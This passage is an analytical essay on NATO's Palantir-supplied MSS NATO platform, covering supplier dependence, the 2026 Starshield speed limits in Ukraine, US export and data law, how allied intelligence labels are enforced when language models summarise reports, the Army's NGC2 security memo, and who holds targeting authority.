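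This is plausible for a program on NATO's own machines, because the company would need a connection to a classified network that NATO controls to switch it off from outside. NATO's engineers could check by recording all outgoing traffic and by running a copy of the platform for a month with every link to the supplier cut. If they have done so, NATO has not published the result, so the public has only the word of a senior executive of the company that sells the product.

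Software can also stop without an outside signal. Many commercial programs check a licence file and lock some or all functions after its end date. Neither Mosley nor NATO has said whether MSS NATO contains such a check. Engineers could find out in an afternoon by setting the clock on a test copy to the day after the contract ends.

Even if the licence never locks anything, NATO could lose the platform slowly if Palantir stopped sending security patches. At first, the map and the applications would work as before. But researchers and hostile intelligence services keep finding flaws in software, and without the source code NATO could only isolate the affected functions. Eventually, network security staff would have to choose between running a vulnerable platform and shutting it down. NATO's control of updates wouldn't help, because NATO can only approve or refuse updates that somebody has already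 written.

Palantir's engineers might leave, and NATO would then have to repair the software as well as run it. Mosley said that customers can run the software "independently of us" and that many do. That may well be true of daily operation, but repairing a platform is harder than running it. When a nation changes the format of its intelligence database, someone has to rewrite the mapping to the ontology, and when a new version of the core program breaks an application, someone has to work out why. NATO could measure its dependence on Palantir by counting how many faults its own staff fixed last year without calling the company.

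Data and models can also become unavailable. A satellite company or a government can stop supplying images even while the software still works. A model that NATO already holds on its servers will keep working, but its developer can refuse to license the next version, and a contract dispute can lead to a model's removal, as with Claude in US Maven.

So Mosley's assurance addresses the fear of a sudden shutdown from outside, and part of the fear about departing engineers. It does not mention expired licences, patches, data feeds or models. Pressure is more likely to come through these, since a government that wants a concession from an ally can apply it a little at a time and deny doing so.

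Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has taken a harder line than Mosley. *Palantir’s clash with Europe exposes the limits of technological sovereignty* (Oren, 2026) reports that on 27 November he called European officials reckless for turning away from American technology. Karp may be right that Europe would lose capability by doing so. That would be a reason to accept some dependence, but it doesn't show how much dependence there is.

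### The Starshield restrictions

NATO's European members worry about the kind of disruption Ukraine experienced in October 2026. Ukraine's interceptor drones, which chase Russian attack drones, use terminals for Starshield, the military-grade version of SpaceX's Starlink satellite internet. Overnight on 13–14 October, these terminals began losing their connection on fast-moving platforms. By 15 October they worked in motion again, but only up to 160 km/h, according to *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Interceptors must fly faster than that to catch a jet-powered Shahed drone.

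*Senate Democrats demand Elon Musk preserve SpaceX records* (YAC News, 2026) reports that two Democratic senators later dated the October cuts to 13–24 October and wrote that Russia had launched nearly 4,000 strikes in that time. US and Ukrainian officials said service had returned to normal. The speed limit then came back on 12 November, which *Starshield speed limits return in Ukraine* (Bellini, 2026) also covers.

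The explanations contradict one another. Two US officials and a Western official told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House, and a senior Ukrainian official said that Washington had told Kyiv the same. A senior US official said that the president had never made such a request. The White House called the incident a "technical malfunction", according to h.ua's *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say* (2026). Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote that the US government owns and controls Starshield and that the military or the president decides any limits.

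Musk, however, acknowledged that SpaceX had slowed the civilian Starlink service in Ukraine, and accused Ukraine of breaking its terms, which Ukrainian officials denied. Associated Press' *Pentagon watchdog tells lawmakers it won't investigate Starlink slowdowns to Ukraine* (2026) also reports that Vice President JD Vance hinted at coordination between Musk and the White House. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the restrictions were a matter for SpaceX. When the limit returned in November, SpaceX told Axios that it had changed nothing, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Senators Urge SpaceX to Preserve Records on Ukraine Starshield Limits* (2026).

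The timing made Ukrainian and European officials suspect a political motive. President Trump had been pressing Kyiv to stop attacking Russian oil refineries because he blamed the attacks for high energy prices before the midterm elections. The Reuters sources support the view that the White House was involved, but they did not say who gave the order or why.

Finding out through official channels has been difficult. DeLauro and McCollum (2026), two senior Democrats on the House Appropriations Committee, asked the defence secretary who had authorised the restrictions and under what authority. Nine senators from both parties asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate. According to ABC News' *Pentagon inspector general declines to investigate Starlink disruptions in Ukraine* (2026), the inspector general suggested trying the Pentagon's policy office, which called the disruption a contractual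 matter for the Air Force and Space Force. The inspector general then declined to investigate.

Starshield is a service, and every message passes through satellites that SpaceX built and that either SpaceX or the US government controls. An operator can therefore set a speed limit for a terminal in Ukraine from the other side of the world. This technical mechanism does not carry over to MSS NATO, which runs on equipment in NATO's possession. The political position also differs because an American general commands the headquarters that use MSS NATO. If the US government shut the platform down, it would deprive its own commander of the system.

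Weeks after the first cut, neither the US government nor SpaceX had publicly accepted responsibility, so Ukraine could not tell whether to negotiate with the company or the president. NATO could face the same uncertainty if Palantir's patches stopped arriving. The company could blame an export rule, officials could call it a commercial dispute, and both might be partly right. NATO's contract should therefore require written notice of any interruption, with the reason and the name of the authority that ordered it. US secrecy rules might prevent the company from complying, but NATO could then treat an unexplained delay as a warning.

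The Starshield case also shows why an audit should check for partial losses of service. The terminals failed only above a certain speed, which left many uses unaffected but disabled one that Ukraine badly needed. A headquarters that just checks whether its system is running would miss this kind of restriction.

### Intelligence and export permission

In March 2025, the month NATO bought Maven, the United States temporarily suspended intelligence and military assistance to Ukraine, as ECFR notes. In October 2026, American officials threatened to withhold the warnings of Russian missile launches that Ukraine uses to prepare its defences, according to The Straits Times. Trump said on 14 October that the United States was still sharing intelligence.

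This precedent applies to MSS NATO better than Starshield does, because owning the platform gives NATO no right to a nation's intelligence. Any of the 32 members can stop contributing. Losing the American contribution would probably matter most, although the American share of MSS NATO's data is not public. The United States has stronger obligations to its NATO allies than to Ukraine, which is not a member, and its forces in Europe depend on the shared picture. It therefore seems much more likely to delay intelligence or share a narrower selection than to stop sharing completely.

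The failure would be hard to see on the screen. Suppose an American feed supplies most of the vehicle sightings along one stretch of the Estonian border. If the feed stops, the old symbols age and disappear, and no new ones replace them. An officer then sees an empty road on the screen, whether or not Russian vehicles are there. The application that compares this week's traffic with last month's might even report that the threat has fallen. The platform should show the time of the last report from every important source, and mark an area as unobserved when its sources stop reporting.

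Export rules can restrict a system's use without technical interference. In the Storm Shadow case that ECFR describes, the need for Washington's permission was enough to restrict the missile's use. The rules in that case, the US International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), cover software and technical data as well as weapons, and US approval can come with conditions on who uses an item and for what purpose. Some kinds of help, such as training foreigners to maintain a defence system, also need approval.

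How much of this applies to MSS NATO depends on its export classification, which neither NATO nor Palantir has published. Software made for military use may fall under ITAR, while a general commercial product with military uses usually falls under separate, less strict US export rules. If the US government withdrew an approval, the servers in NATO's data centre would keep running, but Palantir might have to stop sending updates and advice, and the slow losses described above would begin.

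US sanctions can have a similar effect. *European Software and Cyber Dependencies*, a study for the European Parliament (Gineikyte-Kanclere, Eggert and Skiotyte, 2025), cites Microsoft's suspension of services to sanctioned users as an example of a political decision abroad that disrupted operations in Europe. Sanctions against NATO are hard to imagine while the United States belongs to it, but sanctions could affect a smaller company whose application runs on the platform.

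A restriction on use would probably hurt a single nation more than NATO. The North Atlantic Council decides by consensus, so the United States can already block a NATO operation, and a condition in an export licence would add little to that power. But a country with its own copy of Maven, such as Poland, might want to use it in a conflict that Washington was trying to stay out of. The Storm Shadow precedent is closest to that situation. Poland's assurance that Palantir can't shut down the Polish system remotely doesn't address restrictions on use.

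### Company staff and the German database

Vice Admiral Daum refused to let company staff into Germany's national database, but he was still interested in what the software could do for it, according to Reuters' *Germany's military shuns Palantir for now, cyber chief tells Handelsblatt* (2026). Digital Today reports that he was also worried that outsiders, particularly people linked to Palantir, help to operate NATO's Maven platform, whose analyses Germany already receives.

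Six months later, Mosley replied for Palantir that the customer decides whether company employees help operate the system at all. Gray reports that any who do would be citizens of the country concerned and hold the necessary security clearance. Bradley says that NATO personnel operate MSS NATO.

Daum and Bradley may both be right. A NATO officer can operate the platform every day while a Palantir engineer has an account for repairs. "Operate" could mean using the applications, managing the accounts or keeping the servers running, and neither side has said which it means. A dated list of every account held by a company employee, with its permissions, would settle the matter faster than more interviews.

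Citizenship and clearance partly address Daum's objection. They make it less likely that an engineer is a spy, and they put the engineer under German law. But the engineer still works for Palantir, which can reassign its staff, and clearance does not stop an honest person from copying the wrong file. Mosley's offer to let customers run the software alone would address the objection more directly, but customers would then need their own people to do the repairs, and armed forces have trouble hiring them.

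NATO could allow suppliers limited access to the system. It could give an engineer a temporary account for one fault, have a NATO administrator watch the session, and close the account the same day. Engineers could do most development on a copy filled with invented data. Faults that appear only with real data are harder to handle, and staff at a headquarters under pressure will be tempted to leave the temporary account open. An auditor can catch this by comparing the number of active supplier accounts with the number of open repair requests. Twelve accounts and two requests would show that some accounts had been left open.

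### What US law can make Palantir hand over

Two US laws come up most often in this argument. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires providers of communications and remote computing services under US jurisdiction to comply with court orders and similar demands for electronic data in their "possession, custody, or control", even if the servers are abroad. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets the government require certain communications providers to help collect foreign intelligence, usually in secret.

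Gineikyte-Kanclere and colleagues conclude that keeping data in Europe does not by itself protect them, since US authorities can still demand them from an American company that hosts them. This is a sound objection to many products that American cloud companies sell in Europe as "sovereign", but it does not apply directly to MSS NATO, because NATO is the host. A court can order Palantir to hand over files it holds, but the company cannot produce a database that it neither holds nor can reach. The CLOUD Act does not require companies to build a new way into a customer's system.

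The protection therefore depends on what data Palantir receives or can access. Suppose the platform crashes, and a NATO technician sends Palantir an error log that contains the names and positions of twenty units. Palantir would then possess the log, and a US order could cover it. A remote support connection is a harder case, because a court might decide that an engineer who can open the database has "control" of it. FISA is more difficult to rule out, since it can require assistance as well as documents. It might cover Palantir, depending on whether the company counts as a communications provider in its work for NATO. NATO might never learn that a company had received such a demand.

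A legal order could in any case require Palantir to hand over its own files. These probably include source code, design documents, emails and years of repair requests, which could reveal a good deal about how NATO has set up its platform. NATO can reduce the exposure by holding the encryption keys itself, removing real data from error reports and allowing no permanent remote connection. A promise from Palantir to resist an order would protect NATO less, because the company would eventually have to obey the order or break the law.

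Washington already has most of the data in MSS NATO, because American officers, including SACEUR, use the platform, so it would have little need to order Palantir to hand that data over. The legal risk is greatest for information that a nation has shared with some of its allies but withheld from the United States.

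## Connecting national data while keeping national restrictions

A nation that gives intelligence to NATO usually attaches conditions. Some limit who may read it (its releasability), so a British report might be releasable only to Estonia and the United States. Others limit how it may be used. A nation might let every ally look at a satellite image but forbid them to pick targets from it. MSS NATO is useful because it combines data from many nations, but combining data is also the easiest way to break such conditions. A nation that doesn't trust the platform to follow its conditions can send less intelligence.

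NATO has traditionally protected information by controlling who can get onto a network. Lieutenant Colonel Lubecke, Task Force Maven's AI chief, told SIGNAL Media that the weakness of this "walled garden" is that anyone who gets past the wall has access to everything behind it. NATO's Data Strategy for the Alliance, which the North Atlantic Council approved in February 2025, aims instead to protect each piece of data at its source, under rules its originator sets. The strategy also sensibly asks for a balance between "the responsibility to share and the need-to-know", but it leaves hard cases unresolved.

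### How a label controls access

Suppose an Estonian officer writes a report about vehicles near the border and wants only certain allies to read it. The officer's software attaches a label in the STANAG 4774 format. Isode (2026), a white paper from a company that sells labelling software, reproduces a sample label from the 2025 CWIX exercise. It identifies the security policy that applies, gives the classification as SECRET, lists Australia under "Releasable To", and includes a creation date and a review date nine years later. The security policy is a separate file that defines which markings exist and which combinations are valid. In Isode's messaging program, the user ticks countries in a list, and the program greys out any that the policy doesn't allow for a SECRET message.

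STANAG 4778, the standard for binding labels to data, allows different labels for different parts of a document, so one secret paragraph need not make the whole document secret. It also allows an optional digital signature. To sign a document, the software computes a short fingerprint of the text and label together and signs it with a private key. The receiving system repeats the calculation. If somebody has changed a grid reference or added a country to the label, the fingerprints will not match. Lubecke says MSS NATO keeps restrictions cryptographically bound to each data object as it moves between NATO's systems.

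The platform lets a user open the report only if the user's clearance and nationality both satisfy its label. If the report is SECRET and releasable to Estonia, the United Kingdom and the United States, a German officer can't open it, even with TOP SECRET clearance.

To enforce restrictions on use, the platform has to check the application as well as the person, because one officer may do several jobs in a morning. It can then keep an image tagged "not for targeting" out of a targeting application. Lubecke says that users "can't even make the mistake anymore".

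Tagging an image to keep it out of targeting does not fully prevent its use there. If a computer-vision model finds a vehicle in the image, the detection becomes a new object in the ontology, and a targeting application could pick it up unless that object also carries the tag. An analyst can also read the coordinates off the image in one window and type them into another. The tag prevents careless mistakes, which are probably the most common kind, but someone still has to check where the coordinates in a target proposal came from.

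The signature shows that nobody has altered the label since the officer signed it, but the officer may have chosen the wrong label. The signature also doesn't hide the text, so a signed report is still readable on any system that doesn't check labels, unless the sender has also encrypted it. *Convergence of NATO & CCEB DCS Standards* (Kille, 2026) reports that NATO and the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) met in May 2026 to plan common encryption standards. They still have to specify how allies will manage each other's keys. Kille heads Isode and has products to sell, but this part of his account lists unfinished work.

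### Federated networks and unlabelled files

Both labelling standards belong to Federated Mission Networking (FMN), which grew out of allied forces' difficulty exchanging data in Afghanistan. FMN publishes its standards in numbered sets called spirals, and NATO's catalogue of interoperability standards lists the two labelling standards in Spiral 5. Lubecke described FMN's progress over a decade as "incremental" and "really hard", in contrast to his own team's pace. But his team needs FMN's work, because the platform can enforce a foreign label only if it can read it.

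NATO cannot make nations label their data early. NATO (2026) advises members and FMN affiliates to follow its information and communications technology strategy, which becomes mandatory only when they join certain federated networks. A nation can therefore put off starting until the week it joins an operation.

NATO has also been slow. It issued its technical specification for binding labels to data, *Metadata Binding Mechanism* (2017), at the end of that year. In June 2026 the alliance was still seeking a basic tool to label emails and Microsoft Office documents on its Operational Network, according to NCIA's tender notice *Data Centric Security Milestone 1* (2026). Headquarters staff do much of their work in these formats. If they load an unlabelled file into the platform, a person or a program has to guess which restrictions apply.

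Labels must also keep their meaning when converted between national schemes and NATO's. A nation might mark a report "intelligence staff only" when NATO's policy has no equivalent marking. The converter can drop the marking, which lets too many people see the report, or substitute a stricter one, which hides it from some people who need it. Common standards reduce the number of such choices. Kille reports that the Five Eyes countries were developing a labelling standard that was diverging from NATO's, but in early 2026 they aligned it with NATO's for core labelling and access control.

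### Three reports and one summary

Labels work best on data objects that remain intact. They are much harder to apply when a language model generates new text from several reports.

Take a hypothetical case with three reports about the same road near the Estonian border:

- An Estonian radar report counts about 40 vehicles. All 32 allies may read it and use it for any purpose.
- A French satellite image shows that some of the vehicles carry bridging equipment. All allies may see it, but not for targeting.
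- A British intercept contains an order from an officer of Russia's 76th Air Assault Division for the vehicles to be ready by 04:00 on Thursday. Only Estonia, the United Kingdom and the United States may read it.

An officer at Brunssum asks the platform for a two-sentence summary.

If the summary takes the strictest restrictions from all three reports, only Estonian, British and American staff may read it, and nobody may use it for targeting. This protects the restricted facts, but French officers can't read a summary that draws on France's own image, and targeting staff can't use a radar count that Estonia allowed them to use. Adding more sources can only shrink the group of readers. If Poland adds a report that only Poles and Germans may see, no nation may read the summary.

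It is also not always clear which marking is strictest. A report releasable to Estonia and the United States, for example, is neither stricter nor looser than one releasable to France and Germany. Isode's white paper notes that software checks labels against a user's clearance and generally cannot compare one label with another. Palantir's public documentation for Foundry, its general data platform, describes a method that avoids this comparison. According to *Access control propagation*, a dataset inherits the markings of the data that went into it, and Palantir explains elsewhere that a user needs all of those markings to open it. This still restricts readers as much as a strictest-marking rule would. NATO may have configured its own version differently.

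If the summary has no label, all 32 nations may be able to read about the British intercept, and the French image may end up in a target proposal. The officer at Brunssum might not notice, because the summary would be accurate and useful, but British officials would if another ally mentioned the 04:00 deadline in a meeting. The UK might then stop sending intercepts. A platform can limit the damage by showing unlabelled text only to its author. This is irritating, but it makes a missing label obvious immediately.

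The platform can also write a separate summary for each kind of reader. Here it needs four:

| Reader and task | Reports the model may use | What the summary can contain |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, UK and US, general work | All three | About 40 vehicles of the 76th Division, some with bridging equipment, have orders to be ready by 04:00 on Thursday. |
| Estonia, UK and US, targeting | Radar and intercept | About 40 vehicles of the 76th Division have orders to be ready by 04:00 on Thursday. |
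| Other 29 allies, general work | Radar and image | About 40 vehicles, some with bridging equipment, are near the border. Their unit is unknown. |
| Other 29 allies, targeting | Radar | About 40 vehicles are near the border. Their unit is unknown. |

This gives everyone all the information they are allowed to see, but it gives allies different pictures of the same road. On Wednesday evening, a British officer might urge the headquarters to move a brigade overnight without being able to explain why, while a German colleague with the third version sees no reason to hurry. Dozens of reports produce more versions than anyone at the headquarters can check.

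The model should receive only the reports that the reader may see and write its summary from those. If it summarizes all the reports and then deletes the secret parts, some secret information is likely to remain. For example, it might remove every detail of an intercept but still write that "an attack may be imminent", a conclusion it could hardly have reached without the intercept.

The same problem arises when a person wants to lift a restriction from a product. Palantir's *Remove inherited Markings and Organizations* describes how Foundry users can stop a marking from passing to a derived dataset once they have removed or obscured the restricted content. An engineer can fairly easily check that a column of names is gone from a table, but it is much harder to check that a paragraph no longer contains anything a reader could only have learned from an intercept.

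### How a summary gives away its source

Intelligence services often care more about protecting a source than about protecting the fact it supplied. The Russians already know when their vehicles have to be ready, but if they learn that NATO also knows the exact hour, they can work out that somebody is listening to their radios and change their codes. Radar can't detect a deadline, so a summary that includes one points to an intercept or a spy, even if its author leaves out other details about the source.

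Changes in a summary over time can also reveal a restricted report. Suppose Tuesday's summary lists the unit as "unknown" and Wednesday's identifies it with high confidence, while the reports a German reader can open haven't changed. The reader can infer that a restricted report arrived overnight. Two allies can learn even more by comparing their versions. A count such as "based on three sources, two of which you can open" also reveals that a restricted report exists.

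In that last example, an officer needs provenance to judge the output, but complete provenance would expose the source that the label protects. Intelligence services have long used a compromise called a tear line, in which the originating service writes a second, less revealing version of its report for a wider audience. Here the British service might write "the vehicles probably belong to the 76th Division", release that sentence to all allies, and keep the deadline and the intercept to itself. STANAG 4778's separate labels for parts of a document suit this method well, and a model could then build its summaries from sentences that a human has already approved for release.

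Writing separate summaries from permitted reports, with tear lines for the facts that matter most, seems the best option. It keeps the originating nation in charge of the decision that software is worst at. But it needs release officers who can act in minutes, including at night, and NATO's current practice is far from that. Defense News (2026) reports that Major General Paul Lynch, a senior NATO intelligence official, said that allies share even commercial intelligence through exceptions and workarounds. Lynch called for new releasability rules and classification guides, which he described as "unglamorous work". He said allies also have to agree on whose model to use for AI-processed data, with what training data and what confidence threshold. He argued that the path to an advantage from AI "runs primarily through governance", according to Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards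 for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel* (2026).

### Wrong labels and missing pictures

A wrong label looks the same as a right one, so errors are easier to find in patterns across many labels than in single cases. If 95% of a nation's reports carry the same label, its officers may be picking the first entry in the drop-down list. If the share of unlabelled objects from one source jumps after a software update, the adapter has probably started dropping labels. The surest check is to send each nation a random sample of its own data with the platform's current labels and ask whether the restrictions are still correct.

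Most errors probably involve too much secrecy. Releasing a report too widely can end an officer's career, but an officer who restricts one too tightly rarely hears complaints, because the officers who needed it don't know it exists.

ABC News' *For NATO's new data sharing system the biggest hurdle is politics* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes exercises in Estonia in May 2026 in which British and French soldiers had phones with maps of their own country's positions. Neither force could see the other's positions or the data from an Estonian radar scanning for hostile drones, so they couldn't easily tell who was best placed to shoot one down. In another exercise, American and Italian soldiers had the same software on the same phones but couldn't communicate through it because the two forces didn't share data. The Americans instead photographed their maps and posted the pictures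 in a group chat. Such photographs are a good sign that data is over-restricted, and they are also a leak, because a photograph of a map carries none of the labels of the data on it.

Engineers at a US Army laboratory in Wiesbaden have built the Data Backbone to fix this. The system handles unclassified data and is separate from MSS NATO. Colonel Teddy Kleisner of US Army Europe and Africa said the technology works and the remaining problems are "bureaucratic", because deciding what to declassify can take weeks, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *NATO’s data-sharing system faces political hurdle*. Britain is helping to develop the system but says it won't declassify sensitive information just to share it there. The commander of the Estonian Defence Forces, Lieutenant General Andrus Merilo, said allies "always crash into the issue of national rules".

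Ukraine made that decision once for its whole force. A US officer who studied its Delta system said that Ukraine had declassified information about Russian positions to share it widely. When more Russian missiles than usual got through, Ukrainian engineers used Delta's data to discover in less than an hour that the missiles were diving from a different altitude. MSS NATO runs on a classified network, so nations don't have to declassify a report to put it there. They still have to agree to release it to each other, and a faster platform won't speed up that decision if a ministry is reluctant.

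NATO could measure how much the nations' pictures differ by creating a test account for each of the 32 nations, opening the same map in every account at the same moment, and counting the objects each account can see. Some differences will reflect restrictions the nations asked for. But if the Latvian account shows 40% fewer objects along Latvia's border than the American account does, someone should ask the contributing nations whether they intended that.

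### Searches across compartments

Lubecke acknowledges that language models pose a risk to national control of data when they work over large datasets without a framework of safeguards. A conventional search system can check each file's label before listing the file. A language model often gets its material from an index built in advance from many databases. If the program that searches the index has administrator rights, the model may receive passages that the user is not allowed to open and mix them into an answer with no label.

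The safer design gives the search program only the access rights of the person asking. Engineers also have to keep the model's stored answers separate, so that a reply written for an American officer doesn't reappear when a Spanish officer asks the same question. Restrictions are harder to maintain in training. If engineers train a model further on restricted reports, what it learns becomes part of its numerical parameters, and they can't use labels to separate those by nationality. They should therefore train a shared model only on data that all its users may see.

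Testers can look for such leaks with invented reports. They might write a report that a fictional "Colonel Varga" is moving to a real town, restrict it to one nation, and ask the system about the town from another nation's account. If the answer mentions Varga, the separation has failed. Testers should also ask indirect questions, such as how many reports mention the town, because the count can reveal that a hidden report exists.

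Administrators can defeat all of these controls, since someone must be able to create accounts and correct wrong labels. Signs of excessive access include accounts that can open far more than their owner's job requires, labels that vanish without a request from the originating nation, and gaps in the log of who opened what. The person who removes a restriction should not also approve its removal. NATO may need the supplier's help with some of this. Palantir's *Classification-based Access Controls* states that these controls are off by default in Foundry and that configuring the classification markings requires Palantir's involvement.

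### The US Army's "very high risk" memo

A US Army prototype shows how badly access control can go wrong in a new command system. The prototype, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Anduril won a $100 million contract in July 2025 to build it with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies. NGC2 is a different system from MSS NATO and US Maven, and its faults are not evidence of faults in either.

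On 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army chief technology officer responsible for authorising the prototype, rated it "very high risk" in an internal memo. The Reuters report *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (Stone, 2025) gives the main findings. Any authorised user could open all applications and data, whatever their clearance or need, and the system kept no log of what users did. "We cannot control who sees what," Chiulli wrote. The prototype also ran applications from other companies that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three more had over 200 each that still needed assessment. *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* (Pomerleau) reports that Chiulli blamed "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without real oversight.

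Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that it had already fixed the problems in the normal course of development. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform, which may be true, but much of the memo concerned missing controls and other companies' applications. Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025) reports that Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, said the fix had been to turn on features that its Lattice software already had. That is reassuring about the product, but it also implies that the prototype's builders had left existing protections off, which is rather alarming.

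BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025) reports that Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the memo had helped with "triaging cybersecurity vulnerabilities". In early October he told Reuters that the teams had fixed many issues within days or weeks and that he thought only one application still had vulnerabilities. The Army's under secretary, Mike Obadal, objected to the memo and said that a conversation with the right people would have been enough. That is debatable for a single army, but it would be a bad rule in an alliance, because a nation whose data are at risk may not have been part of the conversation and needs a written record.

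The Army kept the system and in June 2026 chose Anduril to lead the common data layer (DefenseScoop, 2026). By August NGC2 had more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, and the Army said each one went through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before use. In a recent test, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically isolated the application, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). These measures address the complaint about unassessed applications. They don't show whether users can still open data without the right clearance, the problem that would worry NATO's members most.

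Colonel David told the AFCEA conference that MSS NATO is the alliance's most advanced platform for managing identity-based access and need-to-know. NATO hasn't published a test of that claim, and the platform's applications, many of them built by NATO staff, expose it to some of the same risks that NGC2 faced.

NGC2 also did well in public while Chiulli's memo was still secret. Later that September, Anduril reported that soldiers had used the system to fire 26 live artillery missions, and that they fired in seconds while a crew with older equipment struggled with delays. Nothing in the memo contradicts this. A system that lets everybody read everything may even run faster and look better in a demonstration, because no check stops a user. NATO members who are shown how quickly MSS NATO can combine their data should ask whether the national restrictions were switched on during the demonstration.

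## Dividing decisions among software, staff, commanders and nations

NATO has detailed written rules on who makes which decision, and buying decision-support software does not change them. But a commander usually chooses from the options on the screen, so whoever prepares those options has some of the commander's power.

Most command decisions do not involve attacks. In *Artificial Intelligence and Military Operations Research*, SHAPE's chief data officer, Gustave (2026), compares manual and AI-assisted ways of rerouting supplies, predicting how many spare parts a mission will use, and allocating fuel and ammunition. Gustave also describes a tool that helps a commander identify which forces could carry out a plan. The tool uses AI to clean up inconsistent data from the 32 nations and produce measures for a dashboard. Staff question the results through a language model, and the answers guide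 the search for units.

Software can count tank battalions and the commander can judge whether the plan needs more, but only a nation can commit its battalions. Gustave's slides also mention filling gaps in data with predictions from past patterns, such as estimating a vehicle's fuel use from its speed and the terrain. If software filled in readiness reports the same way, the dashboard might show 40 working tanks that no nation had reported, let alone offered. The display should mark such estimates, and staff should call the nation before planning around them. NATO's rules are much stricter for targeting than for planning because nobody can reverse a strike, whereas there is usually time to correct a planning mistake.

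### The joint targeting cycle

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), which predates the purchase of Maven by more than three years, divides targeting into six phases. The operation plan identifies the commanders who hold engagement authority, the power to order an attack on a target. They may delegate it further if the plan permits, after considering the type of target, the risk and the likely collateral damage (unintended harm to civilians and their property). In the table, the "joint commander" is the officer in charge of the whole operation.

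| Phase | What software can do | What people must decide | Who has authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Intent, objectives and guidance** | Search old plans, draft text, simulate outcomes | What the operation should achieve and which kinds of target it may attack | The North Atlantic Council approves the kinds of target, the rules of engagement and the permitted collateral damage |
| **2. Target development** | Detect objects, link reports, fill target folders, flag protected sites | Whether an object is a lawful target and serves the commander's objectives | A validation board under the joint commander or a delegate; validation does not permit an attack |
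| **3. Capabilities analysis** | Match weapons to targets, estimate collateral damage | Whether the force can attack the target lawfully, and how to reduce the harm | Staff recommend; nobody orders an attack yet |
| **4. Decision and assignment** | Rank targets, propose who attacks each one | Which targets to approve, and whether the expected harm is excessive | The joint commander, up to set limits; SACEUR or the Council above them |
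| **5. Mission planning and execution** | Plan routes, send orders, track the target | Whether the target is still valid, and whether to cancel | The commander with engagement authority; the people who carry out the attack share the duty to cancel |
| **6. Assessment** | Compare images from before and after | Whether the attack worked, whom it harmed and whether to repeat it | A new attack needs a new approval |

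The second column lists what software of this kind can do, because NATO has not published which tasks it gives to MSS NATO. In 2021 NATO lacked some of the tools for the most detailed work. It relied on its members to measure exact coordinates, match weapons to targets and estimate collateral damage, and it used the American method for those estimates.

A possible target starts on a list of candidates, moves to the joint target list once the board has validated it, and reaches the joint prioritized target list if the commander approves it. Only the last list is a formal order to attack. An application's ranking of targets can look very much like that list, so the platform should clearly distinguish the two.

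If the expected collateral damage exceeds the joint commander's limit, or the target is politically sensitive, the decision goes to SHAPE, where a board examines the target. SACEUR then approves it, rejects it or refers it to the Council.

Targeting boards are too slow when a mobile missile launcher will drive away in 15 minutes. For such cases, the commander has a matrix prepared in advance that lists the types of urgent target, who may order an attack on each, and how much collateral damage that person may accept. According to the doctrine, these attacks may involve higher risk. The time software saves is most valuable in these attacks, but they are also where the fewest people review its output. The people who wrote the matrix also made part of the decision in advance, without knowing which building the launcher would be parked beside.

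### Rankings, defaults, thresholds and time limits

The platform's settings can shift authority in a similar way. Suppose a model finds 200 possible rocket launchers and assigns 90% confidence to 100 of them and 70% to the rest. If those figures are accurate, 90 of the first group and 70 of the second are real. With the display threshold at 80%, the commander sees 90 real launchers and 10 false ones, and never learns about the other 70 real ones. Lowering the threshold to 60% would show the commander all 160 real launchers, along with 40 false ones.

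A low detection threshold puts more civilians at risk from false detections, and a high one leaves more launchers free to fire at NATO's troops. Choosing between those risks is a commander's job, but on the platform an engineer may have set the threshold during installation.

The way software ranks options can also influence a commander's choice. Suppose it ranks aircraft by time, distance and fuel, as in the US Maven demonstrations. An aircraft with a smaller bomb might spare a house next to the target but arrive 12 minutes later, so it would rank near the bottom. A commander in a hurry tends to start at the top of the list, even if the system shows the expected civilian harm on another screen.

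Decision-support software rules out some options before anyone sees them. Working out the best use of many weapons against many targets can take a computer hours or days, and Gustave describes neural networks that "prune" the calculation to find good solutions almost immediately. They discard most combinations without fully calculating them. This is a reasonable way to save time, but it leaves the commander unable to ask about the discarded options.

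Default options matter most for national refusals. A platform might require a nation's representative to press "approve" before the headquarters can use that nation's aircraft, or it might give the representative ten minutes to object and then treat silence as consent. Both designs formally preserve the veto, but under the second a nation can lose it if its representative is busy for those ten minutes.

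Time limits can also exclude people from decisions. If a recommendation expires after five minutes, a legal adviser who needs ten cannot advise on it. When time runs out, the safest default is to let the recommendation lapse or send it to a more senior officer.

### Who may change the settings

The targeting annex to a NATO operation plan already contains the criteria for identifying a target, the matrix for urgent targets, the method for estimating collateral damage and the delegations of engagement authority. A confidence threshold for targets belongs there too, but neither NATO nor Palantir has said publicly who may change such a threshold on MSS NATO. NATO personnel set the data rules, which is reassuring about access, but those rules don't cover thresholds or rankings. Staff also build many of the applications, so a captain who writes a tool for sorting targets may unintentionally set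 the headquarters' priorities.

Asking 32 nations to agree on every number would paralyse the headquarters. A workable arrangement would let any user rearrange a map but require the joint commander's approval and a legal adviser's opinion for any change that adds, removes or reorders targets. The Council could set the outer limits, as it does for collateral damage. Changing how a nation gives its consent should require that nation's agreement.

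Engineers can check what a change does by running the previous day's data through the old and new settings and listing the targets that appear, vanish or move. They should also do this when a model changes, because 80% confidence from a new model may not mean the same as 80% from the old one. During operations, warning signs include recommendations suddenly doubling while the enemy's activity stays the same, and national refusals falling to zero the week after someone changes a default.

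### From a person's approval to the weapon

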